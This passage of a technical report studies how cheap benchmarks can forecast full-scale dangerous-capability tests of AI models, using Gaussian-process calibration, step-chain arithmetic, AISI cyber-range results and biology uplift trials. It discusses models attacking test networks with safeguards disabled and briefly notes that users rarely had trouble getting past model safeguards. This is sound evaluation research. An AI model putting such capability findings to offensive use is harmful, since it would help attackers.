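Leaving out one model at a time is a reasonable guard against items that predict well only by luck, because an item that matched 13 models by chance is unlikely to match the fourteenth. But the test is mild here because 11 of the 14 models have a relative from the same developer in the set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5. When *PACE* predicts one of these models, it has usually learned from a close relative, so the set provides less independent information than 14 unrelated models would. A stricter check would leave out all of a developer's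 models at once.

Testing more models would solve the problem. With the 192 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, probably none of 5,000 worthless items would show a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction by chance. They could therefore choose items with some confidence, and three tests of 25 questions each came close to the results of the full set. But the full set was also cheap to run. Nobody will run a laboratory trial on 192 models, so the items in a proxy for such a trial would have to be chosen from knowledge of the task rather than by searching for high correlations. SecureBio, for example, proposes starting from the mistakes that participants made. The few paired results would then be kept back to check the choice.

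## Smoothness: chains of steps, thresholds and saturated tests

Even a high correlation across models leaves open how much the full-scale result changes from one model to the next. The Kennedy–O'Hagan method fills this gap with an assumption about the discrepancy δ. If δ has the squared exponential covariance, its values at two inputs a distance d apart typically differ by

σ √( 2 − 2 exp(−d² / 2ℓ²) )

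where σ is the standard deviation of δ and ℓ is its length scale. For inputs a tenth of a length scale apart, the typical difference is 0.10σ, and for inputs a full length scale apart it is 0.89σ. A smooth discrepancy therefore changes little between neighbouring inputs, and it changes at the same typical rate everywhere, because the formula contains the distance between the inputs but not their location. Ravi, Fediukov and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian process surrogate modeling for regression problems in physics*, use only this covariance function, because some alternatives produce functions too jagged to have a slope.

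A constant rate of change is a strong assumption for AI tests. Suppose success on a full-scale test stays at zero for several generations of models and then climbs to 100% within one generation. A long length scale would make the fitted climb too gradual, while a short one would leave wide error ranges between all the models, even where the success rate is flat.

### Ten steps in a row

A simple calculation shows how such a climb can come about. Suppose that a cheap test measures how often a model succeeds at a single step, and that the full-scale task requires ten such steps in a row. If the steps are independent and equally hard, success on the whole task is the per-step success rate p raised to the tenth power:

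| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Gain on the whole task per extra point per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.02 points |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 1.3 points |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 3.9 points |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.3 points |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.1 points |

On a ten-step task, raising per-step success by one percentage point barely changes a weak model's success rate on the whole task, but adds about nine points to a very strong model's. Models with per-step success rates of 70% and 80% would complete the whole task 3% and 11% of the time. A straight line through those two results predicts 23% for a model with a per-step rate of 95%, but the true figure is 60%.

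However, much of this disappears on a different scale. Taking logarithms of P = p¹⁰ gives

log P = 10 log p

which is a straight line. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's terms, the scale factor is 10 and the discrepancy is zero. Smoothness is therefore partly a matter of how one writes down the results, and part of the jump in the table comes from the use of percentage points.

The logit scale, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, straightens the curve less completely. For a chain of n steps, the slope of logit P against logit p is n(1 − p)/(1 − P). With ten steps, the slope falls from 5.0 at p = 0.50 to 2.2 at 0.80 and 1.0 at 0.99. This change is mild compared with the one in the last column of the table.

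A better scale doesn't make the prediction precise. If per-step success on the proxy test is 0.95, give or take 0.02, success on a full ten-step task could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. A model with a true success rate of 11% will fail all of ten attempts about a third of the time, and the logarithm of its measured success rate is then undefined.

The steps don't have to be equally hard. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model a cyberattack as a series of phases and multiply the probabilities of success in each:

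P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the probability of succeeding in that phase given success in all the earlier ones. With this definition, the formula holds whether or not the phases are independent, and log P is the sum of the logarithms of the p's. But a proxy test usually measures a phase by itself, from a clean setup, and the probability of success there can differ from p.

### When the logarithm doesn't help

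The log scale doesn't help when a model can't do a step at all until it gains some skill. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the ten steps and never at the tenth. Its average score per step is 89.1%, but it never completes the task. Another model that scores 89.1% on every step would complete it 32% of the time. If the first model then learns to do the missing step 90% of the time, its average rises by nine points, while its success rate on the whole task rises from 0% to 82%. No rescaling of the average can fix this, because two models with the same average can have different success rates on the whole task. Evaluators would have to look at each step separately, especially the weakest.

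Dependence between steps is another source of error in the calculation. Suppose a model's success rate at each step of a ten-step task is 0.99 in half of its attempts and 0.81 in the other half. Its average per-step success is 0.90, which would give 35% on the whole task if the steps were independent. It actually completes 51%, because successful steps cluster in the same attempts. Dependence can also lower the result, for example when a careless early step causes problems later. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages.

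Recovering from errors also raises the chance of completing the whole task. If a step has two alternative routes with success probabilities a and b, Anterola and colleagues give its overall probability as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The same formula covers a second try at the same step, provided the tries are independent. A model with a per-step success rate of 0.80 that gets one retry at each step completes the ten-step task 66% of the time instead of 11%. With two retries, it completes the task 92% of the time. Two models with identical scores on single steps could therefore have very different success rates on the whole task if one is better at noticing its mistakes or is allowed more retries.

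According to *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, but failures of this kind would make such tests overestimate it. Irregular's later *Introducing SOLVE+* describes models as now able to chain single tasks into full operations. If so, the relation between single steps and whole tasks has changed from one generation of models to the next, and a correction learned on the older generation would underestimate what the newer one can do.

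### Steady progress on a 32-step network

Cyber ranges are useful for checking the calculation because some of them record how far each attempt gets. AISI's "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the cyber range in ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished three times out of ten. Judged by completed runs, the range went from impossible to possible with one new model, but the average number of steps rose by a bit more than a third.

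Both measures fit a small improvement per step. Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, and seven stopped short, which gives 220 successful steps and seven failures. If all steps are equally hard, its success rate is 220/227, or 96.9% per step. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives 160/170, or 94.1%. At those rates, Mythos Preview should finish 37% of its 32-step runs and Opus 4.6 should finish 14%. They actually finished 30% and 0%, but a model with a 14% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about one time in five. A rise of less than three percentage points in the success rate per step is therefore enough to explain the apparent breakthrough in completed runs.

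Ten runs per model are too few to rule out other explanations. The calculation treats every unfinished run as a failed step, but a run can also end because the model has used up its budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that models kept making progress up to that limit and expects they would continue beyond it. The per-step rate therefore depends on the token budget.

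A second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", shows how one obstacle can hide a model's ability at later steps. The range focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but AISI warns against concluding that the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The two versions are close by almost any measure of distance between models. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first completion of Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss.

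Scoring partial progress makes such results much easier to model than scoring only pass or fail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a score for The Last Ones that rises as the model reaches each of nine milestones, which group the 32 steps. A model that has never finished still gets a score, so researchers can see it getting closer.

### From no successes to only successes on Zero Energy

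The sharpest jump in public results came on Zero Energy, AISI's harder range. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded there, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs (an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth) and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

The test network belonged to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its design had been through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, and that it was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access. Their safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the versions that the public can use.

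A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI treats the test as one in which the attacker already has a foothold. The success rates therefore apply to the later steps of the chain, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Success rates from outside the network would be these rates multiplied by the probability of getting in, which the test did not measure. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

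A jump from 0% to 100% does not by itself refute smoothness. At 95% confidence, a model that fails twelve times in a row could have a true success rate as high as 22%, and one that succeeds eleven times in a row could have a true rate as low as 76%. On a chain of 32 steps, going from 22% to 76% requires the success rate per step to rise from 95.4% to 99.1%, and an ordinary improvement between model generations might be enough for that.

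The rival explanation is that the Astra models have a skill that Sol lacks. AISI found that they treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. It had never seen models do this in its ranges before. This suggests a threshold, although the earlier ranges, unlike Zero Energy, had planted routes and gave models less reason to do research. AISI also says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, which is evidence against a threshold. Sol's failed runs could help decide between the two explanations. If they ended at many different points, Sol was probably a little too unreliable at everything. If they all ended at the same obstacle, it probably lacked a specific skill.

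Cheap tests gave only a modest warning of the difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two on short tasks that each test a single skill:

| Type of short task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The change from no successes to only successes on Zero Energy came with differences of 6, 15 and 1 points. The evasion scores may have mattered little there, since there was no security team to evade, but they could matter a great deal on a defended network. If an attack requires an evasion step at which a model succeeds 52% of the time, and the model gets only one try, the whole attack can succeed at most 52% of the time. Irregular's conclusion about GPT-6 Astra was also more cautious than AISI's result might suggest,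 because the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests.

### Ceilings on the cheap test and floors on the expensive one

Irregular's table also shows two scores of 100%. A test is saturated when strong models all score near the top, so it no longer separates them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, another cyber benchmark, so the next model can't score higher on it.

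Saturation makes the scale factor ρ harder to estimate because ρ is a slope. The standard error of a slope is roughly the noise in the full-scale results divided by the spread of the proxy scores and by the square root of the number of models. With five models and noise of 10 percentage points in the full-scale results, the standard error is 0.3 if the proxy scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. It rises to 4.5 if the scores are bunched near the top with a standard deviation of 1 point. A slope of 1 would then be hard to tell apart from a slope of 9, although an extra point on the proxy barely matters in the first case and is a serious warning in the second.

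Noise in the proxy makes this worse. At a score of 97%, a test with 322 questions has a standard error of about 1 point. If the models' true scores also differ by only about 1 point, about half of the variation in measured scores is noise, and the fitted slope will average about half its true value.

AISI has had this problem with its own short tasks. It measures models by their time horizon, the length of task (in hours a human expert would need) that they complete 80% of the time. Only six tasks in the set are longer than eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. Yet the later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 in only three of ten. With so few runs, this gap could be chance, but if it is real, the results on those six tasks barely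 show it.

AISI's remedy is to make the test artificially harder by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, one fortieth of what they get on the ranges. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps scores comparable over the years, but they now reflect what a model can do on a small token budget, while a well-funded attacker would give it a large one. AISI itself says that this understates what the models can do.

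The opposite problem arises when the full-scale test is too hard. No model before Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. A Gaussian process fitted to those completion rates would have estimated a slope of zero, with a narrow error range because flat data favour a long length scale. It would have predicted with some confidence that the next model would fail too. Fitting the average number of steps completed would have given a better forecast.

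Three models have Zero Energy results, one at 0% and two at 100%. Any curve that rises between Sol and GPT-6 Astra fits these results, whether gradually or all at once. When the usual S-shaped curve is fitted to such data by maximum likelihood, the estimated slope grows without limit, because a steeper curve always fits slightly better.

When success rates reach the top, the time and money needed to succeed can still separate models. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Their success rates are the same, but the newer model was 2.8 times as fast and cost about 60% less. The logarithm of the cost does not saturate as models improve, and a Gaussian process could model it fairly easily. However, a model that never succeeds, such as Sol, has no cost per success.

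### Nonlinear and deep Gaussian processes

If the relation between the two tests is curved, one can also change the statistical model instead of the scale. The nonlinear autoregressive Gaussian process replaces the equation f_H = ρf_L + δ with

f_H(x) = g(x, f_L(x))

where g is an unknown function with a Gaussian process prior of its own. The cheap result becomes an extra input. An accurate function that oscillates wildly in x may be a gently curved surface when one plots it against both x and the cheap result, and a few accurate runs are then enough to learn the surface.

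Ravi and colleagues tested this with a sine wave, sin(8πx), as the proxy function and its square as the accurate one. A ten-step chain is a relation of the same kind, with a tenth power instead of a square. With 50 proxy runs and 8 accurate ones, the Kennedy–O'Hagan model had a mean squared error of 0.37, worse than the 0.25 from the accurate runs alone. With 18 accurate runs, its error was still 0.27. The nonlinear model's error was 0.000007 with only 8 accurate runs. When the true relation was a scaled copy plus a correction, the Kennedy–O'Hagan model did better, and the nonlinear model's error was nearly 60 times as large.

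AISI has tested more than eight models on The Last Ones, so a nonlinear fit to the average number of steps might be worth trying there. But the eight accurate runs in the experiment were free of noise, and Ravi and colleagues knew which kind of relation they had built in. They stress that knowing the relation beforehand helps in choosing the method, and that without this knowledge the predictions need careful validation, which takes more accurate runs. Not counting noise, the usual nonlinear model with one input has five settings to estimate, while the linear model has three. The nonlinear model is also prone to overfitting. Estimating five settings is not feasible with laboratory trials.

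The nonlinear model can have an advantage only if x describes the AI model being tested in some way other than the proxy score, such as by its training compute. If x is the proxy score itself, the extra input repeats the first one.

A deep Gaussian process stacks one Gaussian process on another. The first models the proxy test, and its output, including the uncertainty, becomes an input to the second. Unlike the nonlinear model, it can make predictions at inputs where the proxy test hasn't been run. However, its posterior no longer has exact formulas and must be approximated, usually by summarising each layer with a small set of representative points.

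The method did well on one of Ravi and colleagues' realistic problems, predicting the force on a rover's wheel in soft soil from simulations and physical experiments. With 104 experimental measurements, the best deep model had an error of about 0.12, against 0.76 for a Gaussian process that used only those measurements and 0.235 for the Kennedy–O'Hagan model. However, the deep model's 95% error ranges were much too narrow and often missed the true force. The best recalibration made the ranges about four and a half times as wide on average. Recalibration requires accurate results that the model hasn't learned from, so a developer would need some paired results for fitting the model and others for checking its error ranges. The tsunami simulator's 10 accurate runs were too few for a deep model even without setting any aside for recalibration.

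### Weighting by distance

Nasr, Elham and Sheikh (2026), in *MAST*, object to the Kennedy–O'Hagan model's single scale factor, since the relation between a cheap and an accurate program may differ from one region of inputs to another. Their own method relies on distance. It first fits separate Gaussian processes to the cheap and the accurate runs, and then another to the differences between them. It then replaces every cheap result y_L with a blend:

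new value = W × (y_L + predicted correction) + (1 − W) × (prediction from the accurate runs)

The weight W is small near accurate runs and large far from them. It is the average of dᵅ over the accurate runs within a certain radius, where d is the distance to each run. The radius is the square root of the distance to the nearest accurate run, with all inputs rescaled to between 0 and 1. The exponent α is half the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the computation the two programs need. If an accurate run takes 100 times as much computation as a cheap one, α is 1. A cheap result at a distance of 0.25 from the only accurate run in range then has a W of 0.25, so three quarters of its new value comes from the accurate runs. At a distance of 0.81, W is 0.81.

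A final Gaussian process learns from both the accurate results and the blended ones, with a separate noise level for each. It can also stretch some parts of the input range and compress others, so that the function varies at a more even rate. The logarithm in the ten-step chain serves the same purpose, but here the method has to learn the right stretch from the data.

Nasr and colleagues designed *MAST* for small budgets and report clearly better predictions than those of competing methods. Their tests with two inputs have a budget of about seven accurate runs and 30 cheap ones. But they can spread these runs over the whole range of inputs, whereas full-scale tests of AI models are mostly of whatever models are strongest at the time. The method also relies most on the corrected cheap results far from any accurate run, where the correction is least certain. There the predicted correction approaches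 its prior mean. If that mean is zero, the corrected result is close to the raw cheap one. This is reasonable for two simulators of the same force, but not for a benchmark score and a novice's success in the laboratory.

A more flexible fit also can't reveal a jump that lies between two tested models or beyond them all. If one model scores 0% and the next 100%, the jump could be anywhere between them, and only a full-scale test of a model in that gap would narrow it down. Recording runs in more detail costs less than testing more models. Mythos Preview's ten runs on The Last Ones give ten results if each run is scored only on whether it was completed, but more than 200 if each step is scored, which is enough to look for the steps where the model tends to fail. But because these results all come from the same model, they still count as one paired result across models.

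## From benchmark scores to what people achieve with a model

In a cyber range, the AI model carries out the attack itself, but in most scenarios of biological misuse it only gives advice, which a person has to ask for, judge and act on. A benchmark measures how good the advice is, while the result of a full-scale test also depends on the person's skill, persistence and use of the model.

A simple formula shows where the person enters the Kennedy–O'Hagan equation. For one step of a task, let a be the probability that the person asks a question that could bring out the right help. Let q be the probability that the model answers it correctly, and c the probability that the person recognises the right answer and carries it out properly. The probability that the model gets the person through the step is

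P = a × q × c

A benchmark estimates only q, since experts wrote the questions and nobody has to act on the answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.5 and c is 0.6. The scale factor ρ is then 0.3, and a better model that raises q from 0.80 to 0.95 raises P from 24% to only 28.5%. If people then learn to ask better questions and a rises to 0.8, P rises to 46% with no change in any benchmark score. Users therefore affect the scale factor as well as the discrepancy, so a correction learned from one group can be wrong for the next even if the model stays the same.

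### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues had reason to expect a large effect in the Active Site trial. They chose the AI models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants used them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 40.4% of participants with AI and 18.8% of those with only the internet would complete the core sequence, the three central tasks out of five. A panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%.

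Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, about half of them in biology-related subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before random assignment. Each participant then had 39 sessions over eight weeks in mid-2025, totaling 156 hours, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

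Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with only nine completions, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

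The group with AI had the higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who came to at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12.

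Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the estimate for a "typical" task generalises from only five. It is still the best single number from the trial, because the core sequence alone provides almost no evidence of whether AI helped.

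People with AI also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The group with AI was ahead on every step except the final one of the molecular cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. The probability that AI helped people advance ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. As with the cyber ranges, recording partial progress revealed a difference that did not show up when only completions were counted. With more time, that progress might have led to completions, or both groups might have got stuck at the same late steps.

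### What participants failed to get from the models

The participants' transcripts show that the models could give usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the cloning task they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Wrong advice corresponds to a low q in the formula, and it is the part of the problem that better models are most likely to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

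Participants may also have asked the models for too little. Their use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image, although the work included judging what cells look like. But heavier users did not clearly do better. In cell culture, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high for people who used the models more intensively, but the interval of 0.71 to 2.73 is consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to ask a good follow-up question or to notice that an answer is incomplete. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because their questions already contain the right technical terms.

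Participants also had trouble carrying out correct advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment seems to have been with the models rather than with the work in general.

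The trial did not vary these problems separately, so it can't show how much each contributed, which limits its use for calibration. If wrong answers were the main obstacle, newer models should help novices much more than the mid-2025 models did. If handling equipment was the main obstacle, newer models should help only a little more. If the main obstacle was how novices questioned the models, uplift could rise simply because people have had another year of practice with AI models.

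It is also unclear which users benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in cell culture and found no evidence that prior experience with biology or AI changed the effect. But their participants were all close to novices, and a trial that can barely detect an average effect is unlikely to detect differences in that effect between participants.

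### Novices answering benchmark questions

A study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gives a clearer view of what is lost when a person uses a model. They gave novices the benchmark questions themselves, and the tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, so nobody needed to do laboratory work. The results therefore differ from ordinary benchmark scores only in that a person is involved.

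The study used eight benchmarks and two groups of people. Ten participants without a scientific background spent two months on multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

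AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. Novices with AI did better than those without on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet.

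The exception was a long virology task, on which people scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. Everyone received the scientific paper that contained the key information, so AI could not help them find it. That may be why AI provided no uplift. The organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Many of the models scored higher by themselves than novices did with their help:

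| Benchmark | Novices with AI | AI alone | Novices with AI, relative to AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | 1.32 |

The last column runs from 0.51 to 1.32, so the share of a model's ability that people lose depends heavily on the task, and a single scale factor can't correct for it. The result for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, may be inflated. A few participants found its questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

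Participants seem to have been less accurate partly because they trusted the models too little. Of those with AI, 83% tried to check its answers, and about half were unsure what to do when different models disagreed. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Even when participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, so they had little ability to tell good advice from bad. Refusals don't explain the gap, since about 90% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

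The computer-based study and the Active Site trial used largely the same generation of models from the same three companies, so the models' benchmark scores can't explain why the results differ. The odds ratio for cell culture, Active Site's most favourable task, was about 1.8, compared with 4.16 in the computer-based study. For Active Site's core sequence, it was 0.8. The participants also differed, and only ten people did all the written tasks, but the intervals suggest a real difference between helping someone answer a question and helping them do the laboratory work. A correction learned from computer-based trials would therefore overestimate uplift in a laboratory, perhaps by a lot.

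Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Without the AI-alone results, we couldn't tell whether the novices scored 25% on the molecular biology questions because the models were poor or because the novices used them poorly. A laboratory trial can't test a chatbot alone, because a chatbot can't do the physical work, but experts can grade the advice it gives when prompted well.

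### Anthropic's trials with experts

A model might help experts as well as novices. Anthropic has tested this for several models with a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders assess the written protocols, which nobody carries out. They give each one a score between 0 and 1 and count its critical failures, of which there can be up to 18. Any one of these would probably make the protocol useless.

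Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report published with the model) gives the uplift in score as 1.32 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Participants in the Opus 4 trial had two days, while those in the Opus 4.5 trial had four. Between these two trials, the average score with AI rose by 34%, from 0.498 to 0.668. Dividing these scores by the uplift ratios shows that the average score without AI also rose, by 24%, from about 0.27 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came with the longer trial. Opus 4.5 appears slightly more helpful than Opus 4 if uplift is measured as a ratio, which rose by 8%, but much more helpful if it is measured as a difference in scores, which rose by nearly half, from 0.22 to 0.33.

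Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has the next result in the series, with slightly different figures for Opus 4.5:

| Model | Days allowed | Average score with AI | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |

People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 was judged slightly less helpful, but they warn that the trials are small and lack confidence intervals, so the reversal may be noise. Time limits could also explain the results, which rank the three models in the same order as the number of days participants were given. If participants did better because they had more time, the models could be equally helpful. The revision to Opus 4.5's score also shows that a small change can alter the trend. If the score were 0.61 instead of 0.668,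 with the same control group, its uplift would be 1.80, slightly below that of Opus 4.

Whether Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 depends on the benchmark. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, practically the same. (Anterola and colleagues' table has lower figures, about 38% and 42%, which would suggest a rise.) On a set of "creative biology" questions, the score rose from 0.524 to 0.603, which Anthropic calls a substantial increase. Opus 4.6 was also the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set, while Opus 4.5 had passed it on three.

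Anthropic ran a separate trial of creative biology in which 20 molecular biologists had up to 20 hours to design a new biological workflow. The group with AI scored about twice as high as the group without, but scores did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A benchmark for creative biology went up, while the human trial showed no clear change. The trial result is weak evidence that uplift stayed the same, because a trial with ten people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large.

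Over a longer period, scores and trial results seem to improve together. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in the protocol trial, fewer than for any earlier model, and a score of 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test. No participant produced a complete protocol. We would expect this pattern from a proxy that follows general progress but can't rank two similar models, which is the comparison a developer usually needs if it releases a new model every few months.

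Vaccaro and colleagues' list of past studies includes a rare case of the same model being measured twice. Anthropic's system cards report two trials of drafting plans for acquiring bioweapons, and Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 2.1 in one and 1.5 in the other, though its benchmark score was presumably the same both times. The difference between those two results is larger than the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in the protocol trial. In the trial with the lower figure, Anthropic also tested Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which had uplifts of 1.7 and 2.5. Comparisons within one trial are more trustworthy because the task, grading and time limit are the same for every model.

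No laboratory trial comparable to Active Site's appears to have been published since February 2026, so evidence about the newest models comes from written work and expert judgement. In the system card for its later model Mythos 5, Anthropic considers the model, without safeguards, able to "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic cautioned in the Opus 4.5 card that writing a protocol may correlate poorly with carrying it out, and in the Opus 4.6 card that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

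### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long had to decide when a quick measurement can replace a slow one. A surrogate endpoint is a result that a trial can measure early, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. SecureBio's "correlates of uplift" are named after one family of surrogates, and the theory of surrogates describes what is needed to validate them.

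The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known criterion in 1989. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Besides requiring that the treatment affect both S and T and that S predict T, Prentice required that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help predict the true outcome. The surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A strong correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome doesn't guarantee this, because a drug can also affect the outcome in ways that don't change the surrogate.

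For AI, Z is the model that someone uses, S is its benchmark score and T is whether the person succeeds. The criterion then requires that any two models with the same score give people the same chance of success. In a drug trial, researchers can partly check the criterion because patients on the same drug have different surrogate results. But everyone who uses the same AI model shares one benchmark score, so researchers can't check it at all by comparing one model with no model. They would need two models with equal scores. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have nearly equal scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, and people who used them in trials scored 0.61 and 0.52 respectively. If both trials had lasted equally long and been large enough, this difference would have been evidence that the benchmark doesn't measure something that affects how well people do with a model.

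Because Prentice's criterion is strict and hard to verify, statisticians such as Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs turned to association across trials. They ask whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the true outcome. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true outcome on the other. The trial-level R² is the share of variance in the effects on the true outcome that a line through these points explains. It measures how well the surrogate result of a new trial would predict the treatment's effect on the true outcome.

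Cancer research has validated a proxy, but it took a lot of data. In 2005, Daniel Sargent and colleagues examined whether trials of drug treatment after colon cancer surgery could measure three-year survival without recurrence instead of five-year overall survival. They had data on 20,898 patients from 18 trials, and the treatments' effects on the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.92. Nobody has comparable data for AI, because the published uplift studies are few and too different to plot together.

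A treatment can even worsen an outcome while improving a surrogate that predicts that outcome well among patients, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the death rate.

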